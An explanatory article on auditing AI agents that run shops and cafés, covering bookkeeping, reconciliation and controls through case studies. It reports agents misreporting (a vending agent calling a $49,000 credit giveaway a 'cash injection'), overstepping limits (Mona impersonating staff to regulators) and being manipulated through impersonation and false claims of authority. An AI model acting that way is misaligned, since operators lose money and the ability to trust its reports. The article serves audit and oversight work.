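# Auditing AI agents that control money and inventory

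## What the agent controls and what an audit has to establish

Auditing an AI agent that controls money and inventory means using evidence to establish what the agent did with a business's cash and stock, and whether the business gained or lost as a result. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as ordering goods or changing prices, without a person approving each step. Since 2025, a few agents have run vending machines, a boutique and a café, choosing the stock, setting prices, spending from a budget and dealing with customers and suppliers. The operator is the person or firm that owns the money and stock and is responsible for the agent.

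Most methods for checking on whoever handles an owner's money are old, but auditing an agent is awkward because the agent often keeps the records too. If an agent buys forty candles, enters them in the stock list and later reports that they arrived, all three records come from the agent, so the operator can't use one to independently verify another.

### A shop with an agent in charge

The clearest case is Andon Market, a boutique that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco on April 10, 2026. The company tests whether AI agents can run real ventures. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave the debit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna was told to turn a profit. It chose the goods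 and prices, found contractors and interviewed the staff.

Human staff do the physical work, such as unlocking the door, shelving goods and watching for shoplifters. Luna inspects the floor through photographs and has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster, according to *IEEE Spectrum* reporting quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One clerk sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. That matters for the stock record, because its accuracy depends on how well a person last checked the shelves.

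In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's second week, Luna listed what it could reach: the bank account, procurement, inventory, sales data, email, Slack, a phone system, the website, hiring and scheduling. The list does not separate records that Luna can only read from records it can change, which is the distinction that matters most for an audit. An agent with read-only access to the sales data can still misreport it, but one that can edit the data can also make the records match the false report.

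Public accounts disagree about whether people approve Luna's spending. According to Luna's post, no person approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards beforehand. In September, an SFGate reporter, also quoted by Slashdot, wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" any decision Luna made. The arrangement may have changed over the summer, or one of the accounts may be wrong. An auditor would ask for the card's spending limits and the approval records rather than rely on either account.

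Earlier shops gave their agents less control. In the office shop of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent could change prices at the checkout and email a wholesaler. It also kept notes on its balances and projected cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in the text the model could process at once. Part of the shop's working cash record therefore consisted of the agent's own notes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that for the second phase, the company added an inventory system that always showed the agent what it had paid for an item, but withheld any payment interface so that the agent had to check with a person before buying. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines, describes a similar split, in which agents made the business decisions and people completed purchases and handled refunds by hand.

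The looser arrangement may spread. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that gives agents email, phone, browser and banking access so that other people can hand a business over to an agent.

### One purchase and one sale

A ledger is the double-entry record of what a business owns, owes, earns and spends. The bookkeeper, whether a person or an AI agent, enters every event twice for the same amount, once as a debit and once as a credit. A debit records a cost or an increase in something the business owns. A credit records income, a debt or a decrease in something the business owns.

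Suppose an operator starts a shop with $1,000 in the bank. The agent buys 40 candles at $10 each, and a customer then buys one of them for $18. Leaving out tax and card fees, the entries are:

| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent buys 40 candles | Inventory $400 | Cash $400 |
| Customer pays for one candle | Cash $18 | Sales $18 |
| That candle leaves the stock | Cost of goods sold $10 | Inventory $10 |

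The shop now has $618 in cash and $390 in candles, a total of $1,008, so it is $8 better off than when it started, even though its bank balance fell by $382. Buying the candles exchanged $400 of cash for $400 of goods, so the purchase was not a loss. A candle becomes a cost only when the shop sells it, loses it to breakage or theft, or gives up on selling it.

Double entry catches arithmetic slips and one-sided entries, but not much else. The ledger still balances if the agent enters 40 candles when the supplier packed 36, records a purchase that never happened, or leaves out a sale. To find these errors, somebody has to compare the ledger with something outside it.

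Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same thing, such as the ledger and the bank statement, and explaining every difference. In the example, the bank might show $600 against the ledger's $618 because the card company has not yet passed on the customer's $18. That difference is innocent and should disappear within days. If the bank showed $580 instead, the pending payment would still leave $20 unexplained.

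Stock has to be checked separately, by comparing the inventory record with what is on the shelf. A perpetual inventory record is a running count, updated at each purchase and sale, and here it stands at 39 candles. If a clerk counts only 35, the missing four are shrinkage, meaning stock that is on the record but not found in a physical count. Theft, breakage, a short delivery and an unrecorded sale all produce the same gap, so the operator has a reason to investigate but can't tell the cause from the count alone.

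Businesses also try to reduce such gaps through segregation of duties, which means dividing approval, custody and record-keeping so that no one party can both cause a loss and hide it. By its own description, Luna approves orders, can draw on the cash and works with the inventory and sales records. People have custody of the candles, which is about the only separation of duties in that description.

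### Four questions that come apart

An audit of such a shop has to establish whether the recorded events happened, whether the records include every event, whether the agent was allowed to do what it did, and whether the business made money. A shop can pass any three of these tests and fail the fourth, and each requires different evidence.

To check whether a recorded event happened, an auditor starts from the entry and looks for outside evidence, such as a card charge, a delivery note or the goods themselves. When dozens of requests reached an agent named Vendo at once, it marked some items as procured when they were not, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months*. The order list alone would not reveal that error. A record can also misdescribe an event that did happen. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and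 then listed them as merchandise, The Star reports. If the ledger followed the listing, the payment would be genuine and the count correct, but the shop's books would record bathroom supplies as goods for sale.

To check for missing events, the auditor starts with evidence outside the ledger, such as a bank statement, a supplier's list of shipments or a box on the stockroom floor, and looks for the matching entry. Testing entries already in the ledger, however many, cannot reveal a missing one. In an agent-run shop, whole categories of cost can be missing. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the staff at Andon Market. Andon Labs presumably also pays to run the AI model, which SFGate reports costs far more than the shop takes in as revenue. If those payments leave a different bank account and nobody charges them to the shop, the shop's ledger will match its bank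 statement but omit two of its largest expenses.

The auditor must check separately whether each purchase was permitted, because a purchase can be real and fully recorded but still forbidden. This requires a rule that the operator wrote down beforehand, such as a spending limit, a list of approved suppliers or a minimum margin. Without one, people can only argue afterwards about what the operator would have wanted. The auditor also needs to check whether spending by anyone other than the agent was permitted. Luna dismissed an employee in August 2026 partly for charging snacks to the store's credit card, so somebody besides the agent could spend on it.

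Owners care most about the last question, and good bookkeeping does not guarantee them a good answer. Suppose the candle shop paid Andon Market's rent of $7,500 a month. In a month, the agent takes in $5,400 from selling 300 candles and has $2,400 left after the cost of the candles. Every purchase has a receipt, the bank records match the ledger, the clerk finds every candle that should be there, and the agent has stayed within its limits. The shop has still lost $5,100 before wages, and at that rate it would use up $100,000 in under twenty months.

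Outsiders writing about these shops have had trouble saying how much they lost. The Star reported in April that Andon Market had lost $13,000, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported that Luna had spent about $13,000. Those are different claims, since some of the money presumably went on candles that were still on the shelf. The figures for a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm are also hard to interpret. Daily Sabah reported that it had sold more than $5,700 of goods and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, but that much of the spending went on one-time setup costs. A bookkeeper spreads the cost of equipment over the years it will last, whereas most of the money spent on a permit that expires in December is already gone, and the cash balance alone doesn't show how much went on each.

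An agent's own figures need the same care. Luna estimated that Andon Market had to bring in about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Over thirty days that is $15,000. If the $500 is sales, the rent takes half, and one clerk at $22 an hour for eight hours a day takes another $5,280, so the goods could cost no more than about 15% of their selling price. Few shops buy that cheaply. If the $500 is the money left after paying for the goods, the estimate is plausible. An operator would want to know which figure Luna used and have someone other than Luna do the calculation.

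### Controls, monitoring and audits

People use these three words loosely, but the differences matter when the agent being audited can write its own account of events. A control is a step that prevents or detects an error. Requiring a person to place the final order is a control, and it has worked. Andon Labs recounts that pranksters who copied an employee's Slack profile persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person still had to place it. A stock count is also a control, though it only detects losses and doesn't prevent them.

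Monitoring means watching the operation as it runs. Andon Labs had other AI models read the vending agents' messages in short overlapping stretches and flag obvious trouble in real time. The company acknowledged that, with so little context, these models often could not verify whether an agent was telling the truth. It therefore also periodically exported the agents' histories and had a reasoning model search them for misbehaviour over longer periods.

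That later review looks more like an audit, but it isn't enough on its own. An auditor reaches a conclusion from audit evidence, weighing each piece of information by its source and by who could have altered it. To confirm an agent's message that the candles have arrived, a reviewer needs to see the delivery note or the box, because rereading the message can't confirm the delivery.

### What a small owner normally does

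Few corner shops hire an auditor. The owner compares the ledger with the bank statement once a month to find payments that nobody entered, keeps receipts and supplier invoices to support the entries that were made, and counts the stock every so often (once a year, in many shops) to detect shrinkage. The owner also reviews the figures personally. Checking whether transactions were permitted and whether the shop is making a profit is mostly left to this review, which relies on the owner's own knowledge and memory.

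Accurate records don't show that a purchase made sense. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent in charge of the Stockholm café bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would likely explode. The bookkeeping routine would have found nothing wrong, because the receipt would match the bank charge and a count would find 120 eggs. The staff caught the mistake because they knew the kitchen.

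The routine assumes an owner who knows the business and would notice an absurd transaction on sight. Someone who hands a shop to an agent to avoid running it may never have learned what a candle costs wholesale, and will probably check less often. The agent can also make mistakes that no clerk would. One of Andon Labs' vending agents agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Reconciliation would not catch that mistake, because the $1 payment would match the agreed price.

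People can reasonably disagree about what to add, largely because they differ on how far to trust a record that the agent itself may have written. One view is that ordinary small-business controls are enough, because bank reconciliations, matched invoices and stock counts expose an agent's losses as well as a clerk's, as long as somebody does them. A second view is that the operator must log every action the agent takes, because the books show only the results and not how the agent arrived at them. A third view is that outsiders must verify the results, because an agent that can write the books may be able to write the log as well, and only a bank, a supplier or a person counting the stock can supply evidence that the agent played no part in producing.

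## How shop-running agents have lost money and stock

Choosing between these views depends partly on how agents lose money and stock in practice. Agents have run real shops since early 2025. They have sold goods below cost, given them away, told customers to pay into a nonexistent account, promised credit the shop could never honour and bought food nobody could cook. Most of these mistakes show up in some record, though often not the one an owner would check first.

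### The office shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs had the first Project Vend shop running in Anthropic's San Francisco office by March 2025. It consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad checkout. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed it for about a month. Under its instructions, Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs staff stocked the shop for an hourly fee and also acted as its wholesaler, without telling the agent. The shop lost money, and Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius then sold for less than it had paid.

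In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave the agent a database of customers and orders, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering an item. It also made Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting either to a customer. Prices and waiting times increased, but weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London.

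That is a real improvement, though the agent had a lot of help. A person still approved every purchase, and staff sometimes had to get the agents out of deals they had made with customers. The customers had also begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reported margin covers staff time, the cost of running the models or the laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought to engrave metal cubes in-house. The gain also took time. In August 2025 Andon Labs reported that its seven machines had sold a little over $14,000 of goods and that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular staff intervention.

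By the end of 2025, Anthropic had also given Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. Anthropic wanted to see how the agent coped in a hostile setting outside its control. According to Slashdot, the reporters talked Claudius into giving away its entire inventory, and the machine went bankrupt with a loss in the hundreds of dollars. Anthropic's own account of the trial includes no figures.

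Testers were trying to fool the agents in all these shops. Andon Labs says each of its deployments faced several such attempts on most days, and Anthropic added no new defences against them in phase two. An ordinary shop would meet fewer people trying to fool its agent, so the office losses are more useful for showing what can go wrong than for estimating how much an agent would lose to normal customers.

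### The boutique and the café

Andon Labs' two public shops serve passers-by and have much higher fixed costs. Their agents had far more freedom to spend. The published accounts describe losses mainly from overheads, poor purchasing and weak sales, and few from customers tricking the agents.

Luna, the agent at Andon Market, started with $100,000. The shop had lost about $13,000 by April 23, thirteen days after it opened, according to bzh.life's summary of an article Bloomberg published that day, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In a post from about the same day, Luna described revenue as growing, which could also be true because the shop had no revenue two weeks earlier. Luna also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right,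 and five months after the opening only $60,000 of the original money remained, according to the SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot.

These balances don't add up if the shop was paying all its own bills. The balance fell by about $27,000, from about $87,000 in late April to $60,000 in September, but rent for May to August alone comes to $30,000. SFGate reported that the AI model cost far more to run than the shop took in, so paying for both the rent and the model would have reduced the balance by more than $30,000, even if the shop had bought no stock and paid no wages. Either someone else was paying at least one of those bills or one of the published figures is wrong. An auditor would need the bank statements and records of the lease payments to find out which.

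The Stockholm café went live on April 18, 2026, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini at first. It arranged the electricity and internet contracts, secured permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café earned 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in its first two weeks. That figure must be sales rather than profit, because *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, an Associated Press story carried by Republic World, put total sales at a little over $5,700 in May.

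The café's balance had by then fallen from about $21,000 to under $5,000, which Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes as burning through more than $16,000. But if the café's $5,700 of sales went into the same account, Mona had spent nearly $22,000. Much of that went on one-time setup costs, so the pace of spending in those weeks would overstate the café's normal losses.

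The best first-hand figure comes from Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Its reporter visited in June and read the balance from a screen on the wall. Mona had 18,486 kronor left from the original 300,000. The screen counted from March 15, about a month before the café opened, so the drop of 281,514 kronor includes the setup period. That is about $26,000 at the reporter's exchange rate and about $30,000 at PYMNTS's.

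The Associated Press reported a starting sum of $21,000, which at PYMNTS's rate is close to 200,000 kronor, or 100,000 less than the figure on the screen. Andon Labs may have added money in May, or the two reports may have counted different things. Money from the owner raises the bank balance just as sales do, so an owner who looks only at the balance could mistake a top-up for a recovery.

The café probably needed more money after June. On the day of the visit it had lost another 715 kronor before lunch. If it lost that much every day, its remaining cash would have run out in less than a month. Yet it was still open in November, when Tuutti (2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, not counting coffee, rent or a barista's wages.

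### Selling too cheaply, or for nothing

Claudius lost money on metal cubes because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It also handed out discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and let other customers use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. After one employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where "99% of your customers" were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days.

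A 25% discount turns any item that costs more than three-quarters of its list price into a loss. Bank reconciliation won't catch this, just as it wouldn't catch the $1 Cybertruck. The operator has to compare each sale price with the price on the supplier's invoice. Anthropic's phase-two inventory system showed the agent the purchase cost for the same reason.

Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. If an agent records a gift as a sale at a price of zero, anyone can find it by sorting the sales by price. If it only tells the customer to take the item, the stock record still includes it, and the next count comes up one short, just as it would after a theft. Theft was also possible, since one employee told Claudius that people were taking things from the fridge without paying. Claudius responded by offering the employee a job as a security officer at $10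 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

Some of these losses moved from one category to another. After Anthropic added a second AI agent as Claudius's manager, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that both meant giving up the revenue entirely. An operator who tracked only discounts would have missed the increase in refunds and credits.

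Andon Market has no price tags. Customers pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish summary of the New York Times report. A mug was $28 and a handful of pistachios $14. An operator checking whether Luna charged the right amount would have no shelf price to compare with the sale. Luna can also mishear the product. When the SFGate reporter tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops, but it corrected itself before taking the money. If it had charged for the wrong item at the same price, the stock records for two products would have been wrong even though the cash was right.

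An agent can also lose money by passing up a good sale. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop missed up to $85 in profit, before delivery costs. No money or stock moved, so the shop's books would not show the missed sale, and the only record of it is in the messages between Claudius and the customer.

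### Payments that never reached the shop

Claudius took payments through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that it had invented. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers tried to pay it, or whether any money went missing. The app would presumably have rejected the payment if no account had that name, but if a stranger had an account with that name, the money would have gone to them.

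In the second case, where customers pay the wrong account, the agent might well record the sale, the customer would have a genuine receipt, and the goods would leave the fridge. Only the deposit would be missing. The operator would therefore have to compare sales with the money received, ideally every day, because customers would keep doing so until somebody noticed. The customer's receipt would then show where the money went.

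### The Happy Hour credits

Andon Labs' 2025 safety report describes a vending agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that held a "Happy Hour" and offered everything for $1. One customer found nothing he wanted and asked to buy credit for later, so the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer then asked for 1,000 of those $50 credits for $1,000.

At first the agent misunderstood and offered Ben $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. After Ben told it to do the maths correctly, it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. It also deducted $13 for other orders, leaving him $48,987 to spend.

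A bookkeeper would record what the shop owed Ben as a store-credit liability, meaning credit that customers have not yet spent. A debit reduces that debt. With the store credit at face value, the entries would be:

| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agrees to buy the credit | Due from Ben $1,000; loss on promotion $49,000 | Store-credit liability $50,000 |
| Ben pays with part of the credit | Store-credit liability $1,000 | Due from Ben $1,000 |
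| Ben uses credit for Happy Hour orders | Store-credit liability $13 | Sales $13 |

The table doesn't include cash. On this reading, the shop received nothing and owed Ben $48,987 worth of goods. The loss in the first row matches the "direct loss of $49,000" that Andon Labs reports.

The agent later described the deal very differently. After someone questioned the Happy Hour's finances, it sent Andon Labs an urgent message, calling Ben's $1,000 a "major cash injection". It said the account held about $1,001 and warned that the shop risked bankruptcy without his investment.

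The bank or payment-app statement would show whether Ben deposited $1,000. If he did, the agent was right about the cash, but it had also deducted the same $1,000 from his credit, so the shop owed him $49,987 rather than $48,987. Calling the money an investment would still be wrong, because Ben was buying goods and the shop owed him nearly fifty times what he had paid. If he made no deposit, there was no injection. The shop might already have had $1,001 from earlier trading, or the agent might have added an imaginary $1,000 to a real balance of about $1. The statement's opening balance would show which of these happened.

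Andon Labs doesn't say whether the $1,000 ever arrived, or whether the agent also cancelled Ben's remaining credit when it eventually cancelled the orders from the Happy Hour. A bank statement wouldn't show whether the credit was cancelled, because granting or cancelling credit moves no money. The operator would need a list of every customer's credit and would have to ask the customers whether they agreed with it.

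The $49,000 is therefore best read as a debt the agent created, unless someone shows that the shop paid it. It is more than three times the total sales of all seven machines, so the shop could hardly have honoured it. The cost would also have depended on what Ben bought. If the shop normally charged twice what it paid for goods, $48,987 of credit would have cost it about $24,500. At the Happy Hour price of $1 each, Ben could have asked for 48,987 items, and the cost could have been much higher if he chose expensive ones, as a customer who ordered a Cybertruck had already done.

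The same urgent message listed the cost of goods as about $493,345 and revenue as $40. The cost seems to be an estimate for fulfilling the orders, rather than money already spent, because a person still had to place any purchase. An operator who recorded it as an expense would show a huge loss that probably never happened. But the bank balance alone would not show how close the shop had come to promising half a million dollars of goods.

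### Buying too much, and buying the wrong things

At the Stockholm café, the trouble was mostly with purchasing. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff, Landymore reports. It ordered too much bread on some days and missed the bakery's deadline on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model could process at once. When an old order drops out of that text, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

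That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from the totals. If the agent bought 3,000 gloves in a single order, it may have judged the quantity poorly, or the wholesaler may sell only by the case. If it placed six orders for 500, each while the last box was still full, it may have forgotten the earlier ones. The supplier's order history would show which happened, and the agent's own records might too if they were complete.

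Forgetting has affected agents on more than one model. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, which runs on Claude, forgot a staff policy it had written. By June, Andon Labs had moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the barista noticed that it now checked stock down to the box. These checks evidently didn't make Mona order on time. When the Nextgov/FCW reporter asked for a cinnamon bun, Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable.

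A missed order is easy to overlook because it reduces sales without producing an invoice, a payment or surplus stock. Staff notice when they have to turn customers away, so an operator could ask them to record every item they run out of. Mona also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without working out how the driver would get in or where he could leave the boxes. That kind of mistake is easier to find if the supplier invoices the café for goods that nobody there received.

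Unsuitable stock differs from the other losses because the invoice is genuine and the goods are on the shelf. According to Willison, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches when fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. The shelf was a reasonable list of stock that a bookkeeper should value at less than its cost. At Andon Market, Luna kept ordering candles in every size and scent, and had its smiley-face logo printed on shirts, hoodies and mugs. Spider's Web reports that some of the prints came out as bare circles. An operator could spot most of this stock by listing items that have sold little or nothing since they arrived.

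The café made sandwiches in advance, and they went bad before anyone bought them, until the barista persuaded Mona to stop. Someone presumably threw them away. Unless the staff record what they throw out, a later stock count will show ingredients missing with no sale to explain them, as it would after a theft.

### Promises and false permission

An agent can also commit a shop to spending money later. An engineer at Anthropic offered Claudius a contract to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions for January at $0.65 a pound. If the market price had risen to $1, the shop would have owed the engineer $140. Claudius and its manager were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, Anthropic reports. No money would have changed hands until January, so a ledger that recorded only payments would have left out the deal until then. Mona made a similar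 commitment when it booked a 150-person event at the café without telling the staff.

Several of the worst decisions began with someone claiming authority they didn't have. The pranksters with the copied Slack profile could talk an agent into reselling MacBooks for $5 because the agents could see only users' names, and the copy had the same name as the original. No order went out. At Anthropic, an employee claimed that a whole department had voted on what to call the new manager agent. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After some further confusion, it announced that another employee, Mihir, was the chief executive of the business, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

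In both cases the agent's record of the approval could have looked normal, with a familiar name next to a decision. To verify the approval, the operator would have to ask the supposed approver through a channel that the person making the request didn't control. A forged letter or forged minutes would require the same check.

PYMNTS reports that an agent named Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. The emails would have carried the employees' names, so only those employees could have told the regulators or the operator that someone else had written the messages.

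### Failures and the records that reveal them

| Failure | Trace it leaves | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale below cost | Selling price lower than the purchase price | Sales record compared with supplier invoices |
| Free goods | A sale at zero, or stock missing from the shelf | Sales record and a physical count |
| Payment to an invented account | Sale recorded and goods gone, but no deposit | Bank or payment-app statement; the customer's receipt |
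| Credit sold too cheaply | A large debt to a customer, with little or no cash received | List of credits that customers confirm; bank statement |
| Repeat order | A new order while plenty of stock remains | Supplier's order history and a physical count |
| Missed order | Nothing in the ledger; lower sales | Staff notes of items that ran out |
| Unsuitable stock | Genuine invoice and correct count, but few or no sales | Sales by item; staff who know what the shop can use |
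| Spoiled food | Stock missing with no matching sale | Waste record kept by staff |
| Promise to pay later | Nothing in a ledger that records only payments | The agent's messages and the other party's copy of the deal |
| Approval by an impostor or on forged papers | A normal-looking approval | Confirmation from the named person through a separate channel |
| Profitable sale refused | Nothing in the ledger | The agent's messages with the customer |

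## The case for ordinary controls over cash and purchases

Many of these losses left a trace in records that the agent did not maintain. The card processor records customers' card payments, and the shop's bank and the supplier each record the agent's payments to the supplier. An agent that controls the ledger can enter anything in it, but can't change the bank's records. A person who gets the outside records directly and compares them with the ledger should therefore be able to find missing money without knowing how the agent works or why it acted as it did.

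Small businesses have long experienced theft when nobody makes that comparison. The Journal of Accountancy, a magazine for US accountants, describes an employee, Denise, who stole from a trucking company where nobody independently reviewed her work. Almost any scrutiny of the bank statement could have prevented the theft. CPABC's *Internal Control Considerations*, a primer from the professional body for accountants in British Columbia, tells a fictionalized story of a payroll administrator who took more than US$1 million from an employer that had not divided her duties. Neither case involved an AI agent, but an agent's errors, such as forgetting an order or making up an account number, should be easier to find than theft because the agent mostly isn't trying to hide them.

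### What the official guidance recommends

COSO, a body sponsored by five US accounting and finance associations, publishes a general framework for internal control. COSO accepts that a smaller business's controls may be less formal and still work, so a corner shop can follow the framework without much paperwork. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets internal control standards for federal agencies. The latest edition, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), emphasizes preventing errors over finding them later. GAO reasons that prevention generally costs less, and that finding an error helps only if somebody corrects it in time.

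COSO released guidance on generative AI on February 23, 2026 (Deloitte, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*). *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026) advises businesses to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. The guidance adds controls for AI but keeps the ordinary division of duties. It is professional advice, not the result of a trial on agents that run shops, and the accounting firm KPMG (2026) distinguishes such guidance from COSO's authoritative frameworks.

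### Following the money from the sale to the ledger

Suppose a shop starts the month with $2,000 in the bank. For simplicity, every customer pays electronically, the shop pays for its purchases immediately, and there are no refunds or card fees. During the month, the shop's agent records $2,600 of sales and $1,800 of purchases, so the ledger shows $2,800 in cash. The bank shows $2,350. To explain the missing $450, the operator makes three comparisons.

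The operator gets the list of payments from the card processor's website, rather than from the agent, and compares it with the sales in the ledger. The ledger has $2,600 of sales, but the processor has only $2,470 of payments. The operator asks the customers behind the missing $130 for their receipts and learns that the agent had told them to pay into the wrong account, as Claudius once did in Anthropic's office shop.

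The next comparison is between the processor's records and the bank's. A processor collects card payments and sends them to the shop's bank in batches, called payouts. A single deposit may cover thirty sales, and the bank statement won't show which ones. Stripe, one such processor, offers a *Payout reconciliation report* that matches each payout to its transactions, but only for shops that receive payouts automatically. Stripe's *Payout reconciliation* explains that if the shop decides when to withdraw its money, Stripe can't identify the sales in each payout and the shop has to work them out itself. The shop therefore has a good reason to choose automatic payouts and stop the agent from changing that setting.

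In this example, the processor has sent $2,470 and the bank has received $2,270. The other $200 left the processor at the end of the month and has not arrived yet. Software can make this comparison too. Stripe's *Bank reconciliation* describes a tool that matches payouts to deposits in a linked bank account and shows any amount outstanding.

Finally, the operator compares the payments on the bank statement with the purchases in the ledger. The payments total $1,920 and the purchases total $1,800, because the statement lists two $120 payments to the same supplier and the ledger lists only one.

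| Comparison | Amounts | Difference | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in the ledger and payments at the processor | $2,600 and $2,470 | $130 | Customers paid a wrong account |
| Payouts from the processor and deposits at the bank | $2,470 and $2,270 | $200 | Payouts in transit |
| Payments from the bank and purchases in the ledger | $1,920 and $1,800 | $120 | The agent paid a supplier twice |

The $200 should clear within days, and the operator only has to check that it appears on the next statement. If it doesn't, the operator should call the processor.

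The other $250 is a loss unless the shop recovers it. The $130 will probably be harder to get back than the $120. The customers paid it as the shop had told them to, so the shop can hardly ask them to pay again, and they already have the goods. The operator would have to persuade the account's owner or the payment company to return the money. The $120 went to a supplier the shop knows, which may send a refund or take the amount off the next bill.

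The bookkeeper should correct the ledger without waiting for the money to come back:

| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Customers paid a wrong account | Due from the account's owner $130 | Cash $130 |
| The agent paid a supplier twice | Due from the supplier $120 | Cash $120 |

The ledger now shows $2,550 in cash, which equals the $2,350 at the bank plus the $200 in transit. If the shop gives up on recovering either of the amounts it is owed, the bookkeeper records that amount as a loss instead of as money due. That could happen the same day for the $130 if nobody can find out who owns the account.

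Comparing totals isn't enough, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the agent had also failed to record a $250 sale that a customer paid for by card. The bank would then show $2,600, and the gap would be exactly $200, which the payouts in transit would seem to explain. The operator would overlook both the unrecorded sale and the missing $250. Matching the payments one by one would reveal all three errors. GAO says more generally that a more detailed check is usually more precise.

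The operator also needs to know who explained the gap. An agent might attribute the whole $450 to payouts in transit, and a busy owner might accept that, even though the processor's own report would show only $200 in transit. The University of Wisconsin's *Simple Internal Control Checklist for Small Business Owners* (2025) recommends that someone other than the cashier reconcile the cash every day, and in this shop the agent is effectively the cashier. Where software does the matching, Emett recommends that people occasionally redo some reconciliations by hand.

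These comparisons would still miss a sale if the agent never recorded it and the customer paid through the wrong account. The sale would not appear in the ledger, the processor's list or the bank statement, so only the customer or a stock count could reveal it.

### Checking bills before paying them

The operator found the duplicate payment because the agent had recorded the purchase only once. If it had also entered the invoice twice, the ledger would have matched the bank at $1,920, and the overpayment would have looked like two ordinary purchases. To catch that kind of error, the operator has to check the bills themselves, preferably before paying them.

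The usual method is the three-way match, in which the shop pays a supplier only when the order, the record of goods received and the invoice agree. Suppose the agent orders 40 candles at $10 each, the clerk finds 36 in the box, and the supplier bills the shop $400. The invoice matches the order but not the clerk's count, so the shop pays $360 or waits for the other four candles.

The match is much weaker if the agent supplies the record of goods received. If it marks the candles as received because the supplier emailed to say they had shipped, both the delivery record and the bill rely on the supplier's word. The clerk should record the count somewhere the agent can't edit it, ideally before seeing how many candles the agent ordered, since it is tempting to confirm the expected number. Someone also has to mark the order as paid, or a second copy of the invoice would match the same order and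 delivery, and the shop could pay it again.

A shop that pays by debit card, as Andon Market does, often pays before the goods arrive, so the match can't hold back the payment. The operator can instead keep a list of card charges with no matching delivery and ask the suppliers about the old ones. This fits GAO's advice to strengthen and speed up checks that find errors when the errors can't be prevented. Rent and electricity involve no delivery, so the operator would check those bills against the lease and the meter.

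A simple program can check for duplicate bills. GAO suggests giving every transaction a unique identifier, such as an invoice or order number. The program can block a payment if the same supplier has already used that invoice number, ignoring capitalization, spaces, hyphens and extra zeros so that "INV-0417" and "inv 417" count as the same bill. It can also flag two bills for the same amount from one supplier within a few weeks. A person should review those before the program blocks a payment, because a bakery may properly bill the shop $60 every morning.

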